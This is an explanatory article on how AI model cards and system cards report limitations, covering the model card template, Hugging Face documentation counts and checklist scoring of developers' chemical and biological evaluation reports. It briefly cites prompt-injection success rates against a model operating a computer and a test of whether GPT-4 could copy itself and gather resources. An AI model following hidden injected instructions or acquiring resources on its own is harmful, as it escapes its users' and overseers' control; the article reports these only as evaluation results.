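# How model cards and system cards state limitations and unknowns

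## What model cards and system cards are, and what it means to state a limitation

A model card describes an AI model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card is a longer report on a model as the developer deploys it, and it describes the safeguards around the model, the safety tests and the reasons for the release. The developer writes both documents about its own model and normally publishes them when the model comes out. Outsiders who want to know what a model does badly, or what nobody has yet checked, usually have to start with these documents because the developer holds most of the evidence.

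Developers use the two names loosely. Google mostly uses "model card", while OpenAI and Anthropic prefer "system card", though they don't always use it consistently. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a change from "model card" to "system card" on page 13, but an entry from four days later still refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card".

### The two-page model card

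Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference on fairness in computing in January 2019. They had in mind the failures of commercial face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial systems did not detect her face, and she and her collaborators went on to show that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. Companies had already put the systems into use, and nothing in the accompanying documents would have warned a buyer. A single average score hides such differences between groups, so Mitchell and colleagues asked developers for a one- or two-page record with results broken down by group and by combinations of groups.

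"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. No section is titled "limitations". The template covers limitations across several sections, which together show how much the proposal asked for.

The intended use section of a model card should list uses for which the model is unsuitable, like a warning label on a toy. The factors section should list everything that might plausibly change the model's performance, list the factors the developer measured, and explain any difference between the two lists. For instance, skin type matters for face detection, but a developer may have no test set with skin type labelled. The metrics section should describe statistical uncertainty, such as by giving confidence intervals.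 The ethical considerations section should state who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. If the developer cannot determine these risks, the card should "note that they were considered but remain unknown".

The last section, "Caveats and Recommendations," covers concerns that the earlier sections did not. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using it to state whether the results point to a need for further testing, whether the test data left out any relevant group, any further advice the developer has about use, and what an ideal test set for the model would look like.

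Mitchell and colleagues also filled in two cards as examples, one of them for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its caveats are that the data had no labels for race or skin type, which other researchers had reported as a source of errors, that it recorded gender as one of two classes, and that an ideal test set would add skin type, camera and lighting. The card's charts also show that when the model judged an older man to be smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. This was the worst problem the developers found, and they discuss it in the body of the paper, but a reader who went straight to the card's caveats would miss it.

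"Model Cards for Model Reporting" does not require a company to reveal proprietary training techniques, and it asks for only a few basic facts about confidential training data. It states that a card's value "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and that cards are unlikely to be standardised enough soon to prevent misleading ones, whether deliberate or not. It recommends outside audits as a complement to the cards.

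### System cards and the long release report

A model card describes a model, but people mostly use models inside products. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, February 2022) proposed the system card, an overview of a system's components, how they interact and what data they use. Meta, their employer, published a prototype at the same time for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains the need for system cards with an example: the same image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so a reader would learn little about either product from a card about the classifier alone. Meta wanted both experts and ordinary users to understand system cards. It also listed weaknesses of the format, including that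 a card goes out of date as the system changes and that too much detail could help an attacker.

OpenAI used the name "system card" for a rather different kind of document. Its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), about 60 pages long, mostly reports on safety testing. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model for dangerous behaviour, and described what they found in an early version and in the released version. It counted usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system.

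OpenAI called this card "not comprehensive" and its examples "cherry picked". It noted that its testers tended to have university or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected the risks they looked for. It also said the card did not cover customers' own further training of the model or the model's ability to read images. OpenAI later covered images in its *GPTV System Card*.

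The documents have kept getting longer. AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a news summary, puts the length of the card that Anthropic published with that model in April 2026 at 232 pages. The card covers capability benchmarks, safety evaluations, tests of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and an assessment of the model's welfare. Anthropic (2026) also condenses its cards into plain summaries on a web page, the Transparency Hub, and these serve as short model cards.

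Limitations in the long documents are harder to find because developers correct the documents after release and may put part of their reasoning elsewhere. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic posted a list of changes, which included correcting the model name on several figures. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports on all its current models, separately from any one release. Its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites the August 2026 risk report to explain why Anthropic had become less certain about how its models behave, so readers need that report to see the argument.

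### Who the readers are

In 2023, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. Each respondent seems to have had a slightly different reader in mind. According to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download, thought of people deciding whether to use a model. The Association for Computing Machinery thought of experts, and Mozilla thought of regulators starting an investigation. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted something the "average person" could understand. Researchers at Berkeley valued the long cards but told the agency that these "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities".

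Firms that build a model into their own products probably have the most practical use for a list of its weaknesses. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), from Red Hat, a software company with many such customers, describes limitations as perhaps the most useful part of a system card for an adopter. A firm that knows where a model fails can put a filter or a human check there, but a warning that the model "may make mistakes" doesn't identify where either is needed. Publishing these cards began as a voluntary practice, though legislators have started to require some of it.

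### Four things a reader may not know

A sentence about limitations can reflect quite different situations inside the company that publishes it. Suppose a firm sells a model that summarises hospital discharge letters for family doctors. The firm and its numbers are invented, but the situations are ordinary.

The firm may know of a weakness. For example, its staff may have checked a few thousand summaries and found that about one in forty leaves out the dose of a drug. A useful card gives that figure. Real cards sometimes include such figures. Anthropic reports that attackers who hid instructions in what its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 read succeeded within 15 attempts 24.4% of the time when the model operated a computer through the screen, compared with 0.2% in coding tasks.

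Or the firm may have asked a question and got no clear answer. To find out whether the model does worse on letters about children, it tried 30 of them. The model got 27 right, compared with 29 out of 30 for letters about adults, a gap that could easily be chance. The honest report is that the firm tested for a difference and still does not know whether there is one, which is different from finding none. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-4. It had an outside group run a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and the conclusion was that the model was "probably not yet capable" of this.

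Developers leave some things untested. The firm has never run its model on a letter in Welsh, perhaps because no one thought of it or there was no time before the launch. A developer can state this kind of gap too. Anthropic, for example, said that it had tested Haiku 5.5's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons only with automated tests, and that it had left out trials with human experts and participants because the model was not among its most capable.

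Finally, the firm may withhold something it knows. All the training letters came from one chain of private hospitals, whose contract forbids the firm to name it, and the firm describes them in the card only as "a range of clinical sources". Withholding is a decision about what to publish, so it can apply to any sort of fact, including a weakness or the fact that the firm never ran a test. A firm can withhold information openly or silently. When Anthropic describes its training data as a "proprietary mix", readers at least learn that Anthropic is withholding details.

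The distinctions matter because a doctor's practice would respond differently to each. It can check every dose by hand, run a larger trial on children's letters, run a first trial on Welsh ones, and ask the firm about the hospitals, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. But if the card doesn't mention children, the practice cannot tell whether the firm found a problem, found nothing conclusive, or never looked.

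NTIA compared several cards and technical reports and concluded that the differences between them make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". It observed that if a developer writes a lot about a system's architecture and little about its training data, a reader may wonder whether the system or an executive is responsible for the imbalance.

In the agency's examples, Meta's card for its LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one large collection of web pages and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For Llama 2, Meta disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". Meta surely knew what it had trained the model on, so this looks like withholding. OpenAI openly declined to give GPT-4's size or say how it had built the dataset. The agency found that Google described PaLM 2's intended uses and known limitations but disclosed little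 about its training data.

In all three cases the missing facts concern how the company made the model, and companies generally know that. The harder cases concern how a model behaves, which the developer may not know. A reader can learn much less from a missing result on children's letters than from a missing list of data sources. NTIA did not test how well readers cope with either kind of gap. Its conclusion is a judgement based on a handful of documents and the comments it received, but if anything its examples understate the difficulty.

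*Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), an essay from The AI Research Center, proposes a fairly easy remedy. It accepts that security, privacy or trade secrets may justify withholding some results, but argues that the developer should then name the category of information, give the reason, and say who is allowed to see it. Readers could then tell a confidential result from a test that was never run. This would help a great deal with most developers, though not with one who wanted to deceive.

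### Completeness and candour

A card can be complete without being candid. It is complete if it contains the information that a template or checklist asks for, and many cards fall short of this because they don't fill in the limitations section. Candour means stating what the card's authors know and do not know as plainly and prominently as the evidence warrants.

Two cards could describe the model that summarises discharge letters. The first has all nine of Mitchell's sections. Its caveats section reads "Outputs may contain errors and clinicians should exercise professional judgement." In a table near the end, the firm reports "medication retention" of 97.5%, which is accurate and means that the model left out a drug's dose in one letter in forty. The second card is half a page long, with no licence, description of the training method or breakdown by group. It opens with "This model leaves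 out the dose of a drug in about one letter in forty. Check every dose against the original. We have not tried it on letters in Welsh."

The long card gets full marks on a checklist and the short one fails most of the items, but a busy doctor is safer with the short one. Completeness still matters, because a researcher comparing this model with a rival would need the breakdowns and definitions that the half-page card leaves out. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 show a milder version of the same split, since the company was open about the weaknesses of its testing but refused to give even basic facts about how it had built the model.

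More testing does not by itself prevent misleading reports. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard way to report evaluations of AI systems, notes that even technically rigorous tests can mislead if a developer reports them selectively or obscurely, and that developers have an interest in favourable results. A longer document also gives developers more places to put an unfavourable result where readers may miss it.

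Completeness is also much easier to measure than candour. Anyone with the template can check a card in an afternoon, and a program can check thousands. Judging candour requires comparing what the developer wrote with what it knew, and outsiders seldom know the latter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving auditors access to companies' internal records, and points out that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding. An outsider needs evidence from beyond the card to find out, such as an independent tester's account or a failure discovered after release.

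## Counts of limitations sections on Hugging Face, and studies of the people who write them

The largest checks of whether model cards are complete use Hugging Face because it hosts hundreds of thousands of models and keeps every card in the same place. Anyone can upload a model, and the card is the text file that appears on the model's page. Hugging Face offers a template with a place for limitations, but authors don't have to use it.

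Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) made the count that later researchers usually cite, in *What's documented in AI?*. They listed all 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found model cards for 32,111 of them, or 42.8%. The text of the paper also gives 44.2%, which doesn't match its own numbers. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

### What the 2022 cards contained

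Authors name their sections however they like, which makes sections hard to count. Liang and colleagues drew up categories from Hugging Face's template and had a program look for keywords in both the headings and the text. A mention of CO2, for example, marked a section as being about environmental impact. The program put 89.5% of sections into some category. This figure doesn't show how many sections were categorized correctly, though Liang and colleagues treat it as validating the method. A program that labelled every section "training" would score 100%. The researchers also removed tables, code and images first, so the program may have missed some test results that appeared only in tables.

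With those cautions, these are the shares of cards in which the program found each section:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Sections on uses and on getting started fell between limitations and training sections in how often they appeared. About one card in six had a limitations section, and even among the hundred most downloaded models, the program found no such section in most cards. The limitations sections that did exist were fairly long, averaging at least 150 words among the top 1,000 models, in cards that averaged 384 words overall.

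After adjusting for model type, Liang and colleagues also estimate that the share of model cards with a limitations section fell by roughly a quarter of a percentage point each week, while the share with a training section rose by about as much.

To identify the topics in the limitations sections, the researchers split the text into sentences, used software to group similar ones, and named the groups by hand. Problems with the data, such as biased or narrow training text, appeared in 30.1% of the sections, problems with the model in 27.2%, and disclaimers, such as "not intended for production", in 11.6%. Some descriptions of model problems were specific and useful, like a warning that a summariser may ignore anything after the first 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Others were only warnings that the model might have inherited the biases of the model it was built on.

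These three themes together cover at most 69% of the sections. The rest contained something that the software did not group under any of them. Among the top 100 models, 89.2% of limitations sections had a disclaimer, while 54.0% discussed a limitation of the model. There were fewer than 40 such sections, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the gap is large. Popular models attract more users who might blame the developer, and a disclaimer protects the developer even if it doesn't inform the user.

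### Does a better card bring more users?

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to find out whether detailed model cards increase downloads. The experiment is also relevant to developers who might worry that a frank card will put people off.

The researchers chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded. All were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. It then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it left unchanged.

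The comparison is a difference-in-differences analysis. The researchers first divided each model's weekly downloads by its own earlier average, so that one very popular model could not swamp the rest. They then fitted the equation

Y = β₀ + β₁·(treated) + β₂·(after) + β₃·(treated × after),

where Y is the adjusted number of downloads, "treated" is 1 for models that received a card, and "after" is 1 for the weeks following the upload. β₂ captures whatever happened to all the models over the period, such as a general rise in traffic. β₃ is the extra change among the models that received cards, and this is the estimated effect.

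In the later batch of 16 models, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. The earlier, larger batch showed no effect, as downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for comparison models.

Small samples seem more likely than the Thanksgiving holiday to have hidden the effect in the earlier batch. Liang and colleagues mention both, but Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. The researchers drew the comparison models at random, but they do not describe choosing at random which models would get a card, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected the results.

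The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a limitations section from that of everything else in a 600-word card, including instructions for running the model. Download counts don't show whether users read the warnings. Still, average downloads rose in both batches, and the earlier batch trailed its comparison group by only 0.2 percentage points, which is mild evidence that a fuller card doesn't drive users away.

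*Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024), a personal research project, found that models whose cards had a section on risk, bias or limitations tended to have about 20 more likes. Schölzel warns against reading this as cause and effect, because developers have more reason to improve a model's card when the model becomes popular.

### Later counts, and the trouble with templates

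The 2022 figures are out of date because Hugging Face has grown many times over since then. Schölzel followed cards up to September 2023 and found that the share with a heading about risk, bias, limitations, safety or ethics rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over about three years. Liang and colleagues had found a fall. Both results can be true, because Schölzel looked only at models with at least three likes. The many uploads with fewer likes probably have the least detailed cards, which would lower the rate for the whole site but not his.

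*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) has the most informative later count. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 cards in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14%, and then looked at what the sections contained.

In 52,983 of those cards, the section held only the standard prompt from Hugging Face's template to describe the risks. About 1,500 more had no substance for other reasons, such as only linking to a different card. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named at least one risk. Most of these repeated text from other cards. After removing exact duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 cards with distinct wording, or 0.6% of the total.

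They also reanalysed the 2022 cards and report that the share with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%. This comparison is unreliable because the paper gives the number of 2022 cards with such a section as 5,546 in one place and 4,546 in another, and only the smaller number agrees with the breakdown that follows it. If the smaller number is right, the share was 14% in both years.

The contents of the sections changed much more. In 2022, 4,179 cards (13%) named a risk, compared with 2% of cards in 2024. Hugging Face released new card templates and a tool for writing cards in December 2022. The template was meant to help authors write about risks, but it probably produced tens of thousands of empty sections instead, which a keyword search counts as present.

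Copied sections can also mislead by describing the original model instead of the new one. Suppose someone takes the model that summarises discharge letters, trains it further on letters in Welsh, and uploads the result with the original card. The card still says "We have not tried it on letters in Welsh," and that the model leaves out a drug's dose in one letter in forty, though nobody has measured this for the new version. Both statements were candid when the firm wrote them. A count would record the new card as having an unusually specific limitations section. The copied section may still be accurate, since a model trained further often keeps the original's faults, but the reader can't tell whether anyone checked.

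Many of the original entries were also vague. Rao and colleagues quote risks such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", which apply to every model. Other entries would help a user, such as poor performance on images with compression artefacts or on texts longer than 128 tokens.

They also compared the topics with a database of real incidents. Malicious use made up 22% of recorded incidents but only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned. Developers may be overlooking some of this risk, but the database relies on news reports, and journalists write about deepfake fraud much more readily than about a classifier that performs poorly on long texts. That classifier's developer may also have had no reason to mention fraud.

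### The 500 most downloaded models in 2026

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. All but two had a model card, and 376 (75.2%) had what the paper calls "safety-specific fields".

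This figure isn't directly comparable with the one from 2022, when 39% of the top 100 had a limitations section, so the large apparent improvement may not be real. Chae and colleagues searched for words drawn from a US government list of AI risks, and many of those words are very common. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, "availability" towards information security, and "environment" towards environmental impact. A card that advertises a model's "advanced reasoning capabilities" is therefore counted as discussing both information security and weapons. These were the two most common categories, at 288 and 256 models, probably in large part because of this overlap.

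The 75.2% seems to be the share of cards with at least one word from the list. If so, the cards for about 120 of the most popular open models contained none of the words "bias", "harm" or "capabilities".

Chae and colleagues also found that, within the top 500, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these words a card contained. The developer mattered more: cards from Meta and Google contained many, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. This is consistent with the finding that the top 100 models in 2022 had fuller cards than the rest of the site. A model with some users probably gets a better card than one with none, but among already popular models, more downloads seem to make little difference.

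The paper's most persuasive complaint is that safety sections often say a model "may generate harmful content" without saying what anyone tested, what failed, or how much effort the failure took to produce. Chae and colleagues propose a template with separate spaces for known failures and for things the developer did not test, plus checkboxes for common gaps such as safety in other languages or large-scale misuse. This would help readers tell an untested question from a negative result, at least when authors fill it in honestly. But authors left the existing template blank 52,983 times, and checkboxes are even easier to fill in without thinking.

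### When a missing section hides nothing

A low count of limitations sections may matter little, because most models on Hugging Face have no users to mislead. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards* (2025), Toma, Grewal and Bezemer found that 71% of models there had no downloads and 91% had no likes in January 2024. Many were toys or spam. A rate for all cards gives a student's homework exercise, where a missing limitations section harms nobody, the same weight as a model that thousands of firms use.

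The information may also be elsewhere, such as in a research paper or the base model's card. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a language model wrote cards from the material that accompanies each model. It left many more sections empty when it did not have the research paper.

Automated counts can be too low because the software misses information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories for about 98,000 Hugging Face models and found technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. It found no intended uses or ethical considerations for any model. But model cards do describe intended uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026), for example, found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The zeros almost certainly come from the way the software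 extracted the information, and it may also have missed information in the other categories.

Even so, counts for broad samples of the site tend to be similar. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which 18% reported information about bias, close to the 17.4%, 14% and 16.7% in the other studies. About one card in six probably mentions limitations or something similar. It is much less certain how many of those mentions would help anyone, and Rao and colleagues' 2% is the best available figure for this, at least up to 2024.

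### What users ask about

Toma and colleagues studied the questions that readers ask about models on Hugging Face. Each model has a discussion page, and they used a language model to pick out 11,278 discussions that contained a question. They then recorded 419 separate questions by hand from a random sample of these discussions. Two of the researchers decided which part of the template by Mitchell and colleagues, if any, should contain the answer to each.

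They found a place in the template for 178 of the questions, or 42.5%, and concluded that a card following the template could have answered these. That figure is closer to an upper bound than an estimate, because an author could fill in the template's space for training details and still leave out the detail someone wanted. For 22 questions, the answer was already available when the user asked, usually in the card and sometimes in the model's tags or its parent model's card. Still, it is useful to provide answers in advance, because nearly a third of the discussions never received a reply.

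None of the 178 questions belonged under ethical considerations or caveats. Half were about basic details of the model, such as how the developer trained it, how much text it could take in, or whether the licence allowed commercial use. Ten fell under out-of-scope uses, but most of these were about how one model differed from another. Of the questions that fit nowhere in the template, the largest group was about how to run the model.

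The people asking questions on Hugging Face mostly wanted to get a model working, but Schölzel notes that users of the site name risk information among the things they most want from a card. People may sincerely say they want to know about risks and still ask about the error message when a model fails to load. Users also can't easily ask about a weakness they have no reason to suspect. Running out of memory is obvious at once, but a user may never find out that a model does worse on women's voices. The lack of questions about limitations is therefore weak evidence that users don't need this information, though it does mean that card authors are seldom asked for it.

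### Why authors leave limitations out

Counts don't record authors' reasons, but several studies give some idea of what gets in the way.

Liang and colleagues cite a study by Hugging Face of its own users, which found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. A likely reason is that no tool lists a model's weaknesses as a by-product of training, so someone has to look for them. Authors already have the training settings and can paste them in, and some software writes them into the card automatically. Software also fills in carbon emissions. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section in 2022, 542 had text generated by a model-building tool.

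Each card in the download experiment took 40 minutes, which is enough time to gather what people already know about a model but not to test, for example, whether a speech recogniser works for speakers with Scottish accents. A limitations section written this way will mostly repeat general warnings or the parent model's faults.

According to Toma and colleagues, *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found that authors filled in a model's basic details most often, that the information was frequently vague, and that documents often sent readers elsewhere for the rest. Bhat and colleagues favour nudging authors towards fuller documentation. What happened with Hugging Face's template suggests that a nudge needs to be harder to skip than placeholder text.

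People who write model cards have little incentive to describe limitations better. Liang and colleagues point out that scientists also play down the limitations of their studies, even though they face peer reviewers, and nobody reviews a model card before it is published. Rao and colleagues suspect that many people who adapt an existing model reuse its risk section. Schölzel's preliminary analysis suggests that authors rarely revise a card once they have finished it. If that holds generally, a weakness that users discover after release will usually be recorded only on the discussion page, where later users have to search for it.

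## Scoring the large developers' documents against checklists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long cards, and nearly all of them probably contain the word "limitations", so a keyword search for it would tell a reader very little. To learn whether a card answers the important questions, someone has to read it against a checklist. Researchers have done this for a few dozen documents at most, so their results are less representative of AI developers in general than the Hugging Face counts, but a careful reader's mark is more informative than a keyword match.

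### What a report on dangerous abilities should contain

The large developers test whether a new model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and they cite the results when arguing that the model is safe enough to release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should publish about these tests. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. It leaves out trials with human volunteers and open-ended attempts by experts to misuse a model.

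A low score on such a benchmark has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability. The testers may have done a poor job of elicitation (the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's full ability). The model may also have refused questions it could have answered, in which case the score is little help in predicting what happens once someone finds a way around the refusals. A reader can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right. McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers present their reports in the style of scientific papers but often leave out basic details of method.

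STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger that the test bears on, the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the origin of the marking criteria, and details of the human or automatic markers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods for bringing out the model's ability |
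| Performance | Average or best scores, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores on the same test and who the people were, or a reason for having none and something else to compare with |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the results that would have changed it, forecasts for coming models, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

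Ruling out an ability means concluding from test results that the model lacks it, and ruling in means concluding that the model has it.

Of all the categories in these checklists, interpretation comes closest to requiring candour. Most other items are facts a developer could copy from a lab notebook. A developer that filled in the last row honestly might have to admit that its staff had three days to study the results, or that one of its biologists disagreed with the conclusion.

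STREAM lets developers omit details that could help an attacker from the public report if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body.

### How three reports from 2025 scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the scores show what the developers chose to report without prompting. They don't show whether the developers would follow the standard now.

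For each criterion, a rubric lists the minimum a report needs to be marked "partially satisfied" and the further details it needs to be marked "satisfied". For most tests, two analysts independently marked every criterion, noting their reasons and the passages they relied on. All three researchers then reviewed the marks together, settling most disagreements by discussion and a few by majority vote. Before finalizing the marks, they sent them with the reasons to each company's safety team and considered any objections. For lack of time, only one analyst did the initial marking of the Gemini report, but all three researchers discussed it afterwards.

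The procedure is careful for work that needs so much judgement. Its main weakness is that the same people chose the criteria and scored the documents, and they say reasonable observers could disagree with some of the results.

STREAM has 28 criteria, but Reed and colleagues count 23 when they add up the results because some criteria are alternatives. Three apply to tests with human markers and three to tests with an automatic marker. Another three apply to tests with a human baseline, meaning the score of people on the same test, and two to tests without one. The total of 23 includes only one of the two sets for markers and leaves out the two criteria for tests without a baseline. Fewer criteria apply to some tests, such as those with no human baseline, which have at most 22.

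At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight of them. No report met the other seven. These figures are flattering, because they take the best mark that any test in any report received. Single tests did much worse:

| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3, questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
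| Claude 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The two better reports answered roughly half of the checklist questions about their best-reported tests, and Google's report answered about a quarter. Coverage also varied within a single report, as the two rows for o3 show.

The companies could easily have supplied much of the missing information, and noticeably improved their reports, by following their competitors' best practices. For example, all three used a version of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals for its results without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without labelled confidence intervals.

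The missing human scores mattered a good deal in Google's case because its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was better, but not whether it was good enough to be a concern. A score below that of human experts is a natural reason to rule out a dangerous ability. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was possibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts faced a harder format. Even so, the added scores place the model near or above expert level, which the comparison with earlier models could not show. The papers containing the expert scores were already public when Google released its report.

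### What none of the three reports contained

The criteria that no developer met include a sample question from each test, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have led to a different conclusion.

Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, covering "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but gives no example. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which have very different implications for risk. Developers have reason to keep questions private, since published ones can end up in the training data of later models and some are dangerous in themselves. But one example reveals little of a test, and in an earlier study OpenAI printed a sample question with the sensitive parts blacked out.

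Missing elicitation details make a low score hard to interpret. OpenAI's report on o3 fairly describes its evaluations as a "lower bound for potential capabilities", but a reader would still want to know how far the model's true ability might exceed the score. It is probably not far above the score if the testers gave the model good tools and many attempts, but it could be far above if they asked each question once in plain words. Developers may withhold these details because they would help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest letting an outsider check the methods and vouch for them publicly.

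The most serious gap seems to be that the documents don't state which results would have led to a different conclusion, and secrecy explains this gap less well than the others. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, which is more helpful, but didn't say how it would weigh the tests together. If a model passed the threshold on four tests out of seven, a reader of the Claude 4 report could not work out whether four was enough to change the company's conclusion, or whether any number was. Without stated conditions, a company can decide that almost any set of results supports the release.

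Developers can reply that they weigh all the evidence together and that fixed rules would be too crude for a young science. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only that a company publish, before testing, an example of the evidence that would signal a much higher risk than it expects. The company could still change its mind later if it gave its reasons. The request seems modest, since the example would take about a page. It has to be published before the tests because a condition written afterwards could be chosen to fit the results.

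### Two models with the same score

The virology test also shows how a choice of method can hide a result. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the test, in which a model must identify what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI ran it as a multiple-choice test with one correct answer per question. Its new model, o3, and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader of the report would conclude that OpenAI had made no progress in this area.

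SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With five options, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time if there is a single right answer, but about 3% of the time in this format, because there are 31 possible combinations of one or more options. The model also has to judge every option rather than only recognise the most plausible one.

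When SecureBio tested both models in this format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI's report had not shown this gain.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling, so that a better model could not score higher. That is possible, but 59% is well short of full marks, and a ceiling that low would need explaining. Chance could also have affected the scores. On a test of 300 questions, for example, a score of 59% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 5.6 points, and OpenAI gave no interval. The two versions of the test also had slightly different questions. The format clearly affected what readers could learn, but the reason is less clear.

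OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. It stated which format it had used, but did not mention that a tie on the easier format might not mean equal ability. For another test in the same report, OpenAI changed the questions on laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended and told readers that this made the test harder and more realistic. A similar sentence about the virology test would have warned readers not to rely on the tie.

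Reed and colleagues chose the three reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading models, or too little about these tests to score, so an industry-wide average in 2025 would have been lower. But Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports are becoming more detailed, and the companies behind the three reports have each released several newer models since.

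### The 2025 Transparency Index on risks and outside testing

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers many more subjects than STREAM, which examines one kind of test in depth, but its questions are much simpler. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, ranging from training data sources to whistleblower protection. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three years, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

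Those totals say little about how developers state limitations, because most of the indicators concern other things. The 2025 edition also has no separate group of indicators on limitations. Earlier editions had one, but Wan and colleagues merged it with the indicators on risks and trustworthiness into a single group of five. The most relevant results come from that group and the ones next to it:

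| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| Its thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| The outside parties it contracted to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
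| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its safeguard tests | 0 |
| The overlap between its training data and its test questions | 0 |

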